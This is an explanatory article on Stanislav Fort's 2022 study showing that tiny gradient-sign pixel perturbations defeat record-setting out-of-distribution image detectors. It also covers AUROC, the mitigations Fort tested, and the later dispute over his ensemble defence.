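# Stanislav Fort's attacks on strong near out-of-distribution detectors

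## The detectors and their record scores before the attack

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong to the kinds of data a machine-learning model learned to handle. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), Stanislav Fort showed that the strongest OOD detectors for images fail under tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels, which can make them accept an image they should flag or flag one they should accept. Fort, a physicist and machine-learning researcher then at Stanford University, had helped bring these methods to record scores the year before. He has also worked at Anthropic, Stability AI and Google DeepMind.

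A classifier with a hundred classes assigns every picture to one of them, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is meant to catch pictures that belong to none of the classes. It computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier's answer goes through. If it is above, the system withholds the answer and may, for example, call in a human, switch to a safe state or decline to predict (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*). The operator picks the threshold, and a stricter one causes more false alarms. Researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

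Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are harder to detect when they resemble the training images. The standard test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in a hundred classes that include fish, flowers, trees and household devices. For a network trained on those classes, CIFAR-100 images are in-distribution. The SVHN dataset, which contains house numbers from street-view photographs, is far-OOD because its images differ from the training images in both style and content. CIFAR-10 is near-OOD because its photographs have the same size and look but belong to ten new classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). By early 2021 several methods scored close to 99% on SVHN, while the record on CIFAR-10 was about 85%, according to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). Part of the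 difficulty comes from the datasets themselves. The bus class in CIFAR-100 and the automobile class in CIFAR-10 both contain vans, and the paper also reports a fox among the CIFAR-10 cats.

Those percentages are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. For example, if three in-distribution images score 800, 1,000 and 1,300, and three OOD images score 1,200, 2,600 and 2,800, there are nine pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image. Eight are in the right order, because only the OOD image at 1,200 scores below an in-distribution image, the one at 1,300. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 88.9%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector ranks the two groups backwards more often than not.

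AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but a high value can make a detector seem better than it is. One network in the 2021 paper had an AUROC of 96.23% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. With a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it would also have rejected 18.73% of the legitimate CIFAR-100 images.

### Four ways to score an image

The sign of the score varies between papers. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) calls the distance from the training data an uncertainty score and its negative a confidence score. The equations in Fort's 2022 paper put a minus sign in front of the distance, but its figures plot OOD images at the high end. The scores below use the sign from the figures, so a higher score always means an image is more likely to be OOD.

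Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a baseline that Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016. It uses only the classifier's output, a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for each class $c$ given the image $x$:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives its most likely class a probability of 97%, the OOD score is 0.03. This score has a weakness because the probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. If an image is unlike all hundred classes but resembles one of them much more than the rest, the classifier gives that class a high probability and the OOD score is low.

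The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by looking one step earlier, at the embedding: the list of numbers $z = f(x)$ by which the network represents an image just before its final classification layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this detector in 2018. To set it up, one runs the training images through the finished network and averages the embeddings of each class $k$ to get a class centre $\mu_k$. One then computes a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far, and in which directions, embeddings typically stray from the centre of their own class. All classes share this matrix, since a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. The score of a new image is its distance to the nearest centre:

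$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\text{MD}}(x) = \min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the space so that a given displacement adds more to the distance in directions where the training embeddings hardly vary. The formula actually gives a squared distance, but researchers drop the word "squared". The method doesn't require retraining the network, which is much of its appeal. Lee and colleagues also combined scores from several layers, but later work mostly uses the last embedding alone.

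Ren and colleagues found that the plain distance does poorly on near-OOD images, and traced the trouble to the sheer number of directions in the embedding space. In a network that had learned CIFAR-100 from scratch, CIFAR-10 images lay noticeably farther out than familiar ones along the 120 directions of greatest variance. Along the remaining directions the two groups lay about equally far out, and those directions added so much to the total that they drowned the difference. The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to all the training embeddings together, ignoring the classes. With $\mathrm{MD}_0$ as the distance to that Gaussian, which has its own centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

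$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k \left[ \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z) \right]$$

The two terms nearly cancel in directions that do not help to tell the classes apart. The remainder is roughly a comparison of two explanations for the embedding, that it comes from a particular class or from the training data as a whole. The AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08% on that network.

The correction did not improve the strongest detectors, at least on ordinary images. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100, the plain distance scored 94.42% and the relative one 93.09%. They suspected that fine-tuning had already removed most of the unhelpful directions. The relative distance did, however, resist Fort's attack better. Müller and Hein later improved distance-based detection by rescaling every embedding to unit length before measuring distances. Across 44 networks for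 ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, this cut the share of OOD images mistaken for familiar ones from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

The remaining score comes from CLIP, a model whose developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and which rates how well a caption fits an image. It needs no training images from either dataset, only two lists of words: the names of the in-distribution classes and the names of the OOD classes. In Fort's 2022 version, with the sign turned as above, the score is the best match among the outside names minus the best match among the inside names:

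$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \max_j \mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{out}_j) - \max_i \mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{in}_i)$$

The 2021 version instead converted all the match scores into probabilities and added them up within each list. Both versions require someone to know in advance what sort of unfamiliar thing may appear, and in many safety uses nobody does.

### The 2021 records

Fort and colleagues took networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. They measured how well MSP and the Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Their main model, the Vision Transformer (ViT), cuts an image into patches and processes them with the same kind of architecture that language models use. It raised the AUROC from about 85% to about 96%.

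| Pretrained network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (convolutional) | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 (convolutional, larger) | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 (pretrained without labels) | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| R50+ViT-B/16 (hybrid) | 96.23% | 92.08% |

A still larger network, ViT-L/16, the detector Fort attacked in 2022, reached 97.98%. (The 2022 text attributes that score to an ensemble of ViTs in one place, but the tables and figures attribute it to the single network.) CLIP scored 94.68% without seeing any labelled CIFAR images. That result depended heavily on the list of outside names, since CLIP scored only 69.49% with the CIFAR-100 names alone. A few real examples of the unfamiliar classes helped even more than names. Training a small extra classifier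 on the ViT embeddings with one image per CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.70%, and using ten per class raised it to 99.46%.

Fort wrote in 2022 that large pretrained models had closed the gap to human performance on many near-OOD tasks. The human figure of about 96% comes from Fort and colleagues, who labelled the images themselves. They wrote a small program that showed 20 images at a time, drawn at random from both datasets, and the player clicked on those that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021, with 3,780 images in all, gave AUROCs of 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, or 95.90% on average. They did not present this as the best a human can do, and they pointed out that remembering ten classes is easier than remembering a hundred.

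A click records only a yes or a no, whereas a detector produces a graded score, which can achieve a higher AUROC. A person who could also mark some choices as doubtful would probably have scored higher. The benchmark therefore shows that the task is hard for people at this resolution, but it is too limited to show that the detectors had overtaken them.

Fort and colleagues suggested that broad pretraining helps by making a network less likely to rely on shortcuts, superficial cues that happen to separate the training classes. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 can rely on such cues, and an unfamiliar image may contain them too. They also plotted a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings of sunflowers and turtles, which are CIFAR-100 classes, and of automobiles, which are not. In a small network without pretraining, the clusters overlapped, and the automobiles lay close to the familiar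 classes. A pretrained ViT separated the three groups both before and after fine-tuning, but it gave the automobiles clearly higher scores only after fine-tuning.

That is suggestive, but other results in the same paper complicate it. BiT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and its smaller version fell short of the old record, so pretraining alone can't explain the improvement. Labels matter too. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k without labels reached 88.78%, against 93.05% for one trained with labels and stopped early so that both classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also almost certainly included many images of dogs and ships. CIFAR-10 is out-of-distribution only relative to the hundred classes used in fine-tuning, and some of the gain may come from the network having already learned its classes during pretraining.

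### What researchers already knew about attacks

None of the 2021 results involved an adversary, but attacks on OOD detectors were already an established subject. Fort credits Chen, Li and colleagues (*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, 2020) with showing that such systems are vulnerable. They cite several groups that had attacked detectors from 2019 on by altering OOD images until a detector accepted them. Chen and colleagues added the reverse attack, altering familiar images until the detector rejected them. In their example of a car that reads road signs, the detector accepts an altered mailbox and the classifier calls it a stop sign, or the detector rejects an altered stop sign and the car ignores it.

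Chen and colleagues attacked detectors built on a DenseNet, a convolutional network without large-scale pretraining. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC of MSP fell from 71.89% to 2.39% and that of the Mahalanobis detector from 70.85% to 17.92%, averaged over six OOD datasets. They also proposed a training method that restored part of the lost performance.

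Lee and colleagues designed the Mahalanobis detector to catch adversarial images as well as OOD ones, and it performed well in their tests. But the attacks in those tests aimed only to make the classifier name the wrong class, without regard to the detector. Chen and colleagues defeated the detector by attacking its score directly.

By 2022 the general weakness was already known. But the detectors Chen and colleagues broke had been mediocre on CIFAR-100 even before the attack, and their test sets were mostly far-OOD, including house numbers and textures. It was reasonable to hope that a network with much better embeddings would be harder to fool, especially since other groups had reported in 2021 that vision transformers withstand adversarial changes better than older architectures. Fort tested that hope on the detectors with the record scores, starting from an AUROC of 97.98%.

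## How small pixel changes defeat the detectors

A detector computes its OOD score from the pixels through a long chain of smooth operations. Calculus therefore gives the slope of the score for every pixel value: how fast the score rises or falls as that value increases. Together these slopes form the gradient, and Fort's attack uses only their signs. To make an OOD image pass as normal, the attacker slightly lowers each value with a positive slope, slightly raises each value with a negative one, computes the gradient again for the altered image, and repeats:

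$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x_t)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the OOD score and $\alpha$ is the step size, which is the same for every pixel value. The same procedure makes a familiar image look OOD if the minus sign is changed to a plus. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the sign step in 2014 as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a one-step attack on classifiers. Fort uses the same name for the repeated version.

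The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. An image of 384 by 384 pixels with three colour channels has 442,368 values. Suppose an attacker may shift each value by 1/255 of the brightness range and wants to lower the score by 2,200. If the score responded linearly, an average slope of about 1.27 would be enough. At that slope, changing a single value from black to full brightness would move the score by only 1.27, on a scale of thousands. The attack works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, and in this linear case would typically move the score by about 3. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, found the same contrast in practice. Even at 16/255, random noise had very little effect on CLIP models compared with computed changes.

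The network's heavy compression of the image also helps the attacker. A ViT-L/16 reduces those 442,368 values to an embedding of 1,024 numbers, so a great many different images share nearly the same embedding, and the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the embedding. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) had already attributed the Mahalanobis detector's vulnerability to this kind of compression.

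### Attacking the score instead of the label

The usual adversarial attack targets the classifier's answer. It starts from an image with a known label, such as a crab, and changes the pixels so that the classifier's output fits that label less and less, until the classifier names something else. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from attacks that aim to fool the detector itself. They complain that work on OOD detection has been ambiguous about which kind of attack "robust" refers to. Their own tests used attacks on the classifier. Of 16 detectors, they rated only the two Mahalanobis variants as even partly robust, and that rating is little evidence of how those two would fare against an attacker who follows the gradient of the Mahalanobis distance.

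An attack on the score needs no label, so it also works on an image of an airplane, which has no correct label among the CIFAR-100 classes. If the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, the attack pulls the image's embedding toward the nearest class centre. Against MSP, it raises the probability of the class that the classifier already ranks highest. For CLIP, it strengthens the best match among the inside names and weakens the best match among the outside names.

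This is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can compute the model's gradients. For the Mahalanobis distance, the attacker also needs the class centres and the covariance matrix, which come from the training data. Lee and colleagues remarked in 2018 that such access is not a mild assumption. Attacking CLIP requires less, since its weights are public and the attacker only has to know or guess two lists of names.

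Lee and colleagues made that remark in an appendix where they ran tests with misclassified images and also attacked their own score. Using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they generated "garbage images" by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. Their detector distinguished these from real test images better than three other methods did, and they concluded that it was robust. But a detector can beat three others and still fail often, and garbage images don't test how it handles small changes to a photograph that a person would still recognise as an airplane.

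### Fort's set-up and two of the images

Fort attacked the ViT-L/16 that had scored 97.98% in 2021, which was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and takes images of 384 by 384 pixels. The attack ran for 30 steps on 128 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, with a step size of 0.0003 that Fort calls arbitrary. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so a step of this size is about a thirteenth of one brightness level. Fort used the AUROC to track how well the detector separated the altered CIFAR-10 images from unaltered CIFAR-100 images as the changes grew. The main results are for a perturbation budget of 1/255, at which no pixel value moves by more than one brightness level. The attack altered the CIFAR images after they had been enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels, which gave the attacker an advantage whose effect Fort measured separately.

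In one of Fort's examples, the attack raised the Mahalanobis score of a photograph of a crab, a CIFAR-100 class, from about 1,000 to about 2,800. Fort describes the original score as confidently in-distribution. In another example, the attack lowered the score of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800 to about 600. The altered airplane therefore scored as more in-distribution than the original crab, and the altered crab scored about the same as the original airplane. A person would still recognize the crab and the airplane in the altered pictures.

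A drop in score as large as the airplane's is enough to bring the AUROC in the previous section's small example close to chance. The in-distribution images scored 800, 1,000 and 1,300, and the OOD images scored 1,200, 2,600 and 2,800. If the attacker moves the 2,800 to 600, that image loses all three of its comparisons. Five of the eight correct pairs remain, and the AUROC drops from 88.9% to 55.6%. If the attacker also moves the 2,600 to 700, only two correct pairs remain and the AUROC is 22.2%.

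An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more normal than a randomly chosen genuine one.

### The results at one brightness step

| Detector | OOD data | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
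| Relative Mahalanobis distance, ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |
| CLIP with both lists of names | CIFAR-10 (near) | 94.68% | below 10% | more than 84 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ViT-L/16 | SVHN (far) | 99.40% | 34.47% | 64.93 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, ViT-L/16 | SVHN (far) | 97.19% | 43.22% | 53.97 |

Only the relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 stayed above 50%, at 71.84%. That is still lower than the 74.98% the plain distance achieved on unaltered images with a network trained from scratch. An attack limited to one brightness step therefore more than cancelled the gain from large-scale pretraining.

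These figures also set a minimum for the share of attacked images that would get through in use. The AUROC is the average, over the attacked images, of the share of genuine images that score lower. A threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images stops an attacked image only if it scores higher than at least 95% of them. If 44% of the attacked images scored that high, the AUROC would be at least 41.8%, above the 41.33% that Fort measured for the Mahalanobis distance. So at least 56% of the attacked airplanes, cats and ships would pass. By the same reasoning, at least 71% would pass with MSP and at least 89% with CLIP.

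Fort calls CLIP by far the least robust technique in the comparison, though the results give only the bound of 10% and the words "a lot", not an exact loss. The ranking deserves some caution because CLIP differs from the other detectors in more than its score. The CLIP model that Fort and colleagues used in 2021 was a ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the ViT-L/16 and had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The result could reflect the network, its training or the way the score compares names. Others have since found CLIP fragile under the same limit on pixel changes when the attack targets its labels. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that the attacked model is spuriously confident in its wrong answers, so low confidence would be a poor warning sign.

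The SVHN results are more surprising because the Mahalanobis distance picks out house numbers almost perfectly without an attack, but under attack it did worse on them than on CIFAR-10. In one example, a house number's distance fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000. The relative distance's advantage also shrank, from about 30 points on CIFAR-10 to about 9 on SVHN. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD tasks might be more vulnerable, which seems right because he tested only one far-OOD dataset and one network. The safer conclusion is that a large visible difference from the training data did not protect the detector. The attack budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but it does not set such a limit for the embedding.

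In one place, Fort mistakenly attributes the 97.98% to an ensemble. In the published version of the 2021 paper, Fort and colleagues list 97.98% for the Mahalanobis distance and 94.28% for MSP with a single ViT-L/16, and 98.11% and 95.15% with the ensemble. The near-OOD rows for the ViT therefore compare the same single network before and after the attack.

### The direction that Fort did not measure

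Fort writes in the abstract that small perturbations can easily fool a detector in both directions, making OOD images look in-distribution or in-distribution images look OOD. But all the AUROC values in the table come from altered OOD images and unaltered in-distribution ones. Fort illustrates the opposite direction with single examples, such as the crab, which show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it does.

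Later work fills part of this gap. Inkawhich and colleagues altered every in-distribution test image in four tasks, using CLIP models without fine-tuning. Their attack pushes an image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. It does not use the detector's score, and the attacker need not know the classes. On a task with photographs of pets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the attack made the detectors reject between 69% and 99% of the images, depending on the model. However, it allowed changes of up to 16 brightness steps, far more than Fort's did. In a two-dimensional projection of one large model's embeddings, images altered by up to 4/255 still lay among the clean ones and formed a separate cluster only at 8/255. An attack on the score itself might need smaller changes, but these results do not establish that false alarms are easy to cause at 1/255.

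Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, come closer to Fort's conditions. They followed the gradient of the score for 40 steps in each direction, at budgets from 2/255 upward, on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. At 2/255, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, the AUROC of MSP was 49.66% when they made familiar images look OOD and 43.06% when they made OOD images look familiar. Both attacks lowered AUROC by similar amounts, so the crab is probably not a lucky example, although this network is far weaker than Fort's.

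An attacker who can alter both in-distribution and OOD images does more harm. In the small example, after the airplane's score has dropped to 600, raising the score of one in-distribution image from 1,000 to 2,800 leaves three of the nine pairs correctly ordered, or 33.3%. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) includes this comparison for a ViT with the relative Mahalanobis distance and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, under its own attack settings. The AUROC was 48.5% when only the OOD images were attacked and 5.8% when both were. Fort's table therefore doesn't show the worst case for a system whose inputs an attacker can alter freely.

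### A weak attack and what it can prove

Fort's attack is also simple. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the budget of 1/255 after 13 steps, and Fort reads the AUROC at that point. Many other values will have changed direction by then and used only part of the budget. Projected gradient descent, which Lorenz and colleagues describe as the standard attack for evaluating a model's robustness, is more thorough. After each step, it returns any value that has exceeded the budget to within it, so it can keep strengthening the attack under the same limit. An attacker can also try several step sizes and starting points.

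The AUROC values at 1/255 are therefore best read as upper limits on how well the detectors would do under the best possible attack. This makes the failures more convincing, because a detector that falls to 41.33% under a basic attack with an arbitrary step size would do no better under the best one. The relative distance's 71.84% is weaker evidence of robustness, because it only measures resistance to this particular attack, and a stronger one might lower it too.

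At the same budget, the ViT ended higher with both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance than the DenseNet that Chen and colleagues had attacked. But it also started higher, and the losses were similar: the DenseNet lost about 70 points with MSP and 53 with the Mahalanobis distance, while the ViT lost about 67 and 57. The attacks, image sizes and OOD datasets all differed, so the comparison cannot show whether pretraining made the detectors modestly more robust. It does show that detectors using record-setting embeddings were still vulnerable.

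Fort concludes that good near-OOD performance and adversarial robustness are separate properties, and that a detector can have one without the other. The results on CIFAR-10 support this, because the ranking of the detectors changed under attack. The plain Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four on unaltered images but fell about 30 points behind the relative distance under attack. CLIP started slightly ahead of MSP and finished at least 17 points behind it. Four scores on two networks are too few to show that the two properties are unrelated in general, but one failure this large is enough to show that a high AUROC on unaltered images does not guarantee robustness.

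## What reduced the damage, and how firm those results are

Three changes raised the detectors' AUROC under attack: using the relative Mahalanobis distance, averaging the scores of two networks, and limiting the attacker to the original small image. Fort recommends the relative distance and averaging as an "easy to use and cheap fix", but expects safety-critical uses to need stronger measures.

### Why the relative distance may resist better

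The relative distance subtracts a background distance, measured to the training data as a whole, which can cancel much of an attacker's gain. Suppose that the nearest class centre and the centre of all the training embeddings are at the same point along some direction, and that an airplane's embedding lies 0.5 away from that point in the same direction. If the variance in that direction is 0.01 within a class and 0.0125 over all the training embeddings, the offset adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to the class distance and 0.5²/0.0125 = 20 to the background distance. An attacker who removes the offset lowers the plain distance by 25 but the relative distance by only 5.

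The two variances are this close only in directions where the classes hardly differ. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance might be 0.1, and removing the same offset would lower the relative distance by 22.5. An attacker therefore has to move the embedding in directions that separate the classes, because moving it in other directions achieves little.

This illustration uses invented numbers, and Fort does not prove that it explains the results. A smaller change in the score is not enough on its own to protect the detector, because the subtraction also brings the scores of familiar and OOD images closer together. In one of Fort's examples, the attack lowered an airplane image's relative distance from about 300, a typical value for CIFAR-10, to about −50, well inside the familiar range.

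Fort says only that the result fits the greater stability of the relative distance that Ren and colleagues had observed. In their experiments with bacterial DNA sequences, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.19% to 53.10% during training, while that of the relative distance rose and then levelled off. This is weak support, because stability during training is a different property from resistance to an attacker.

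The mechanism is uncertain, and the benefit was much smaller on SVHN, where Fort writes that it is "not prominent or does not exist at all".

### Averaging two detectors

Fort's ensemble combines a ViT-L/16 with R50+ViT-L/32, a hybrid that runs a convolutional network before the transformer. Both take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the ensemble's OOD score is the mean of their scores. The attacker knows both networks and follows the gradient of the mean score.

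| Detector at 224 by 224 pixels | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, Mahalanobis distance | 97.72% | 56.14% | 41.58 |
| R50+ViT-L/32, Mahalanobis distance | 96.95% | 54.94% | 42.01 |
| Both averaged, Mahalanobis distance | 97.91% | 68.67% | 29.24 |
| ViT-L/16, relative distance | 96.92% | 69.82% | 27.10 |
| R50+ViT-L/32, relative distance | 97.09% | 68.53% | 28.56 |
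| Both averaged, relative distance | 97.69% | 78.64% | 19.05 |

Fort's paper prints the last loss as 9.05 points, but 97.69 minus 78.64 is 19.05, so the misprint makes the combination's loss look about half its actual size. For the ViT-L/16, switching to the relative distance raised the AUROC under attack by 13.7 points, and adding the second network raised it by 12.5. Doing both raised it by 22.5, a little less than the sum of the separate gains. Even at an AUROC of 78.64%, at least 17% of the attacked images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones.

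Averaging probably helps because the same pixel changes have to lower two scores. If raising a pixel value lowers one network's score and raises the other's, the attacker gains only the difference. The benefit should depend on how much the networks differ. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that projected gradient descent was still extremely effective against randomised ensembles of ordinarily trained classifiers. These classifiers all shared one architecture, and the same altered images fooled every member. Fort averaged two networks with different architectures and did not test a pair with the same architecture.

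A plain average has another weakness, which matters more for false alarms. A Mahalanobis distance can't go below zero, so an attacker who fools only one network can lower the average only so far, but there is no such limit on raising it. If a familiar image scores 1,000 on both networks and the attacker raises one score to 4,600, the average is 2,800, a typical score for a CIFAR-10 image. Fort tested the ensemble only on OOD images altered to look familiar, so the results don't show how well it withstands this attack.

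### Which image the attacker can change

The damage fell most when the attacker could alter only the small original image, rather than the enlarged version used in the main experiment. Fort ran this attack through the enlargement step, computing how the score responds to each pixel value of the original.

| Image the attacker alters | Score | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged, 384 by 384 | Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
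| Original, 32 by 32 | Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 93.11% |
| Enlarged, 384 by 384 | Relative distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Original, 32 by 32 | Relative distance | 97.11% | 90.13% |

The original image has 3,072 adjustable values, and the enlarged image has 442,368. Each original pixel becomes a patch of about 12 by 12 pixels that blends smoothly into its neighbours. An attacker who can alter only the original therefore cannot produce fine patterns in which adjacent pixels of the enlarged image change in opposite directions. If the attack relies on such patterns, it loses most of its power.

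The severe result in Fort's paper depends on the attacker being able to alter the image after it has been enlarged. If the attacker can only submit a 32 by 32 file, which the system then enlarges, the Mahalanobis detector loses about 5 points at this budget. It loses 57 and fails if the attacker can alter the enlarged image. The same concern applies to a system that takes in large photographs directly, because an attacker can change every pixel. Shrinking those photographs first would reduce the attacker's options, but it would also discard detail that CIFAR images don't have and that a classifier may need.

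A small input does not guarantee safety. Chen and colleagues attacked a DenseNet that takes 32 by 32 images directly, and its Mahalanobis AUROC fell by about 53 points at the same budget. This result is more comparable to Fort's small-image test than to his main one, and it suggests that the pretrained ViT may be considerably harder to fool when the attacker can change only 3,072 values. However, Fort's attack was simple, and a stronger one might narrow the difference between the two models.

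The relative distance no longer leads in the small-image test, where it finished 3 points behind the plain distance and lost more from its starting value. Fort nevertheless writes that its benefit, "or at least comparable performance at low strength", persists at low resolution. At 1/255, the results support only the claim of comparable performance.

### How much could be chance

Fort used 128 attacked images for most of these results and only 32 for the resolution experiment. A different draw of images would have given somewhat different AUROC values. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, give an upper limit for the standard error, the typical size of such variation:

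$$\text{standard error} \le \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC as a fraction and $n$ is the number of images in the smaller group, which in Fort's tests is the attacked group. The limit is 4.4 points for the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC of 41.33%, with 128 attacked images, and 4.5 points for the small-image test's 93.11%, with 32. The table shows the limit for the main comparisons, assuming that the errors of the two results in each comparison are independent.

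| Comparison at 1/255 | Gap in points | Limit on its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relative over plain distance, CIFAR-10, enlarged image | 30.5 | 5.9 |
| Relative over plain distance, SVHN | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble over its better member, plain distance | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble over its better member, relative distance | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Original over enlarged image, plain distance | 51.8 | 6.2 |
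| Plain over relative distance, original image | 3.0 | 6.9 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the relative distance's advantage on enlarged CIFAR-10 images or the effect of resolution. The ensemble's gain with the plain distance is about twice the limit, so it is probably real. The SVHN advantage and the ensemble's gain with the relative distance are less certain, and the reversal in the small-image test is too small to interpret.

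These limits are conservative. Cortes and Mohri warn that they often produce intervals too wide to be useful, and the true errors are even smaller if Fort attacked the same images in both halves of a comparison. But the formula accounts only for the choice of images, not for random variation between fine-tuning runs, and Fort tested one copy of each network with one step size.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and the dispute over it

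Fort later built a defence for image classifiers, rather than OOD detectors, that uses both low resolution and ensembles. Its history bears on how far to trust results like those above. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Fort argues that fixed test sets reveal only typical behaviour, and that failures too rare to meet by chance can still be easy to find by searching for them.

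In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) cite the 2022 attack as a case where methods that handled OOD inputs very well were still extremely brittle against a targeted attack. Their classifier receives each image at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They say this reduces the number of dimensions available to the attacker. Having fewer dimensions is probably also why the small CIFAR images were harder to attack in 2022.

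The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on each layer and found that an attack on the final output barely affected the predictions from earlier layers. When an altered image of a dog was classified as a car at the final layer, the classifiers on most other layers still classified it as a dog. The defence combines these predictions into one answer.

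CrossMax combines the raw scores that several predictors give to each class. It does not simply average them, because an attacker could then push one predictor's score high enough to outweigh the rest. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score, so that no predictor dominates, and then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, so that no class wins through one outlier. It then takes the median for each class, or the third-highest score when the predictors are layers of one network. In a test with ten networks at 4/255, 22% of the answers remained correct with both subtractions and 4% with neither.

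The full defence still classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under attack, a measure called adversarial accuracy. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard suite, with a budget of 8/255. The best earlier result on CIFAR-100 was 42.67%, from a model trained on attacked images. This version of the defence did not require that training.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, replied that the defence was not robust and attributed its scores to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients keep an attack from finding harmful changes that exist. Random noise can cause this by changing the gradient from one pass to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average. A model with light adversarial training then kept 39% adversarial accuracy, down from 58%,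 and they took this as a sign that the algorithm was not masking gradients. But the test changed only how predictions were combined and left the other possible causes of masking in place.

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for this defence and reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) found an error in the attack's code, described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change therefore grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Jie Zhang confirmed the problem by email in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake".

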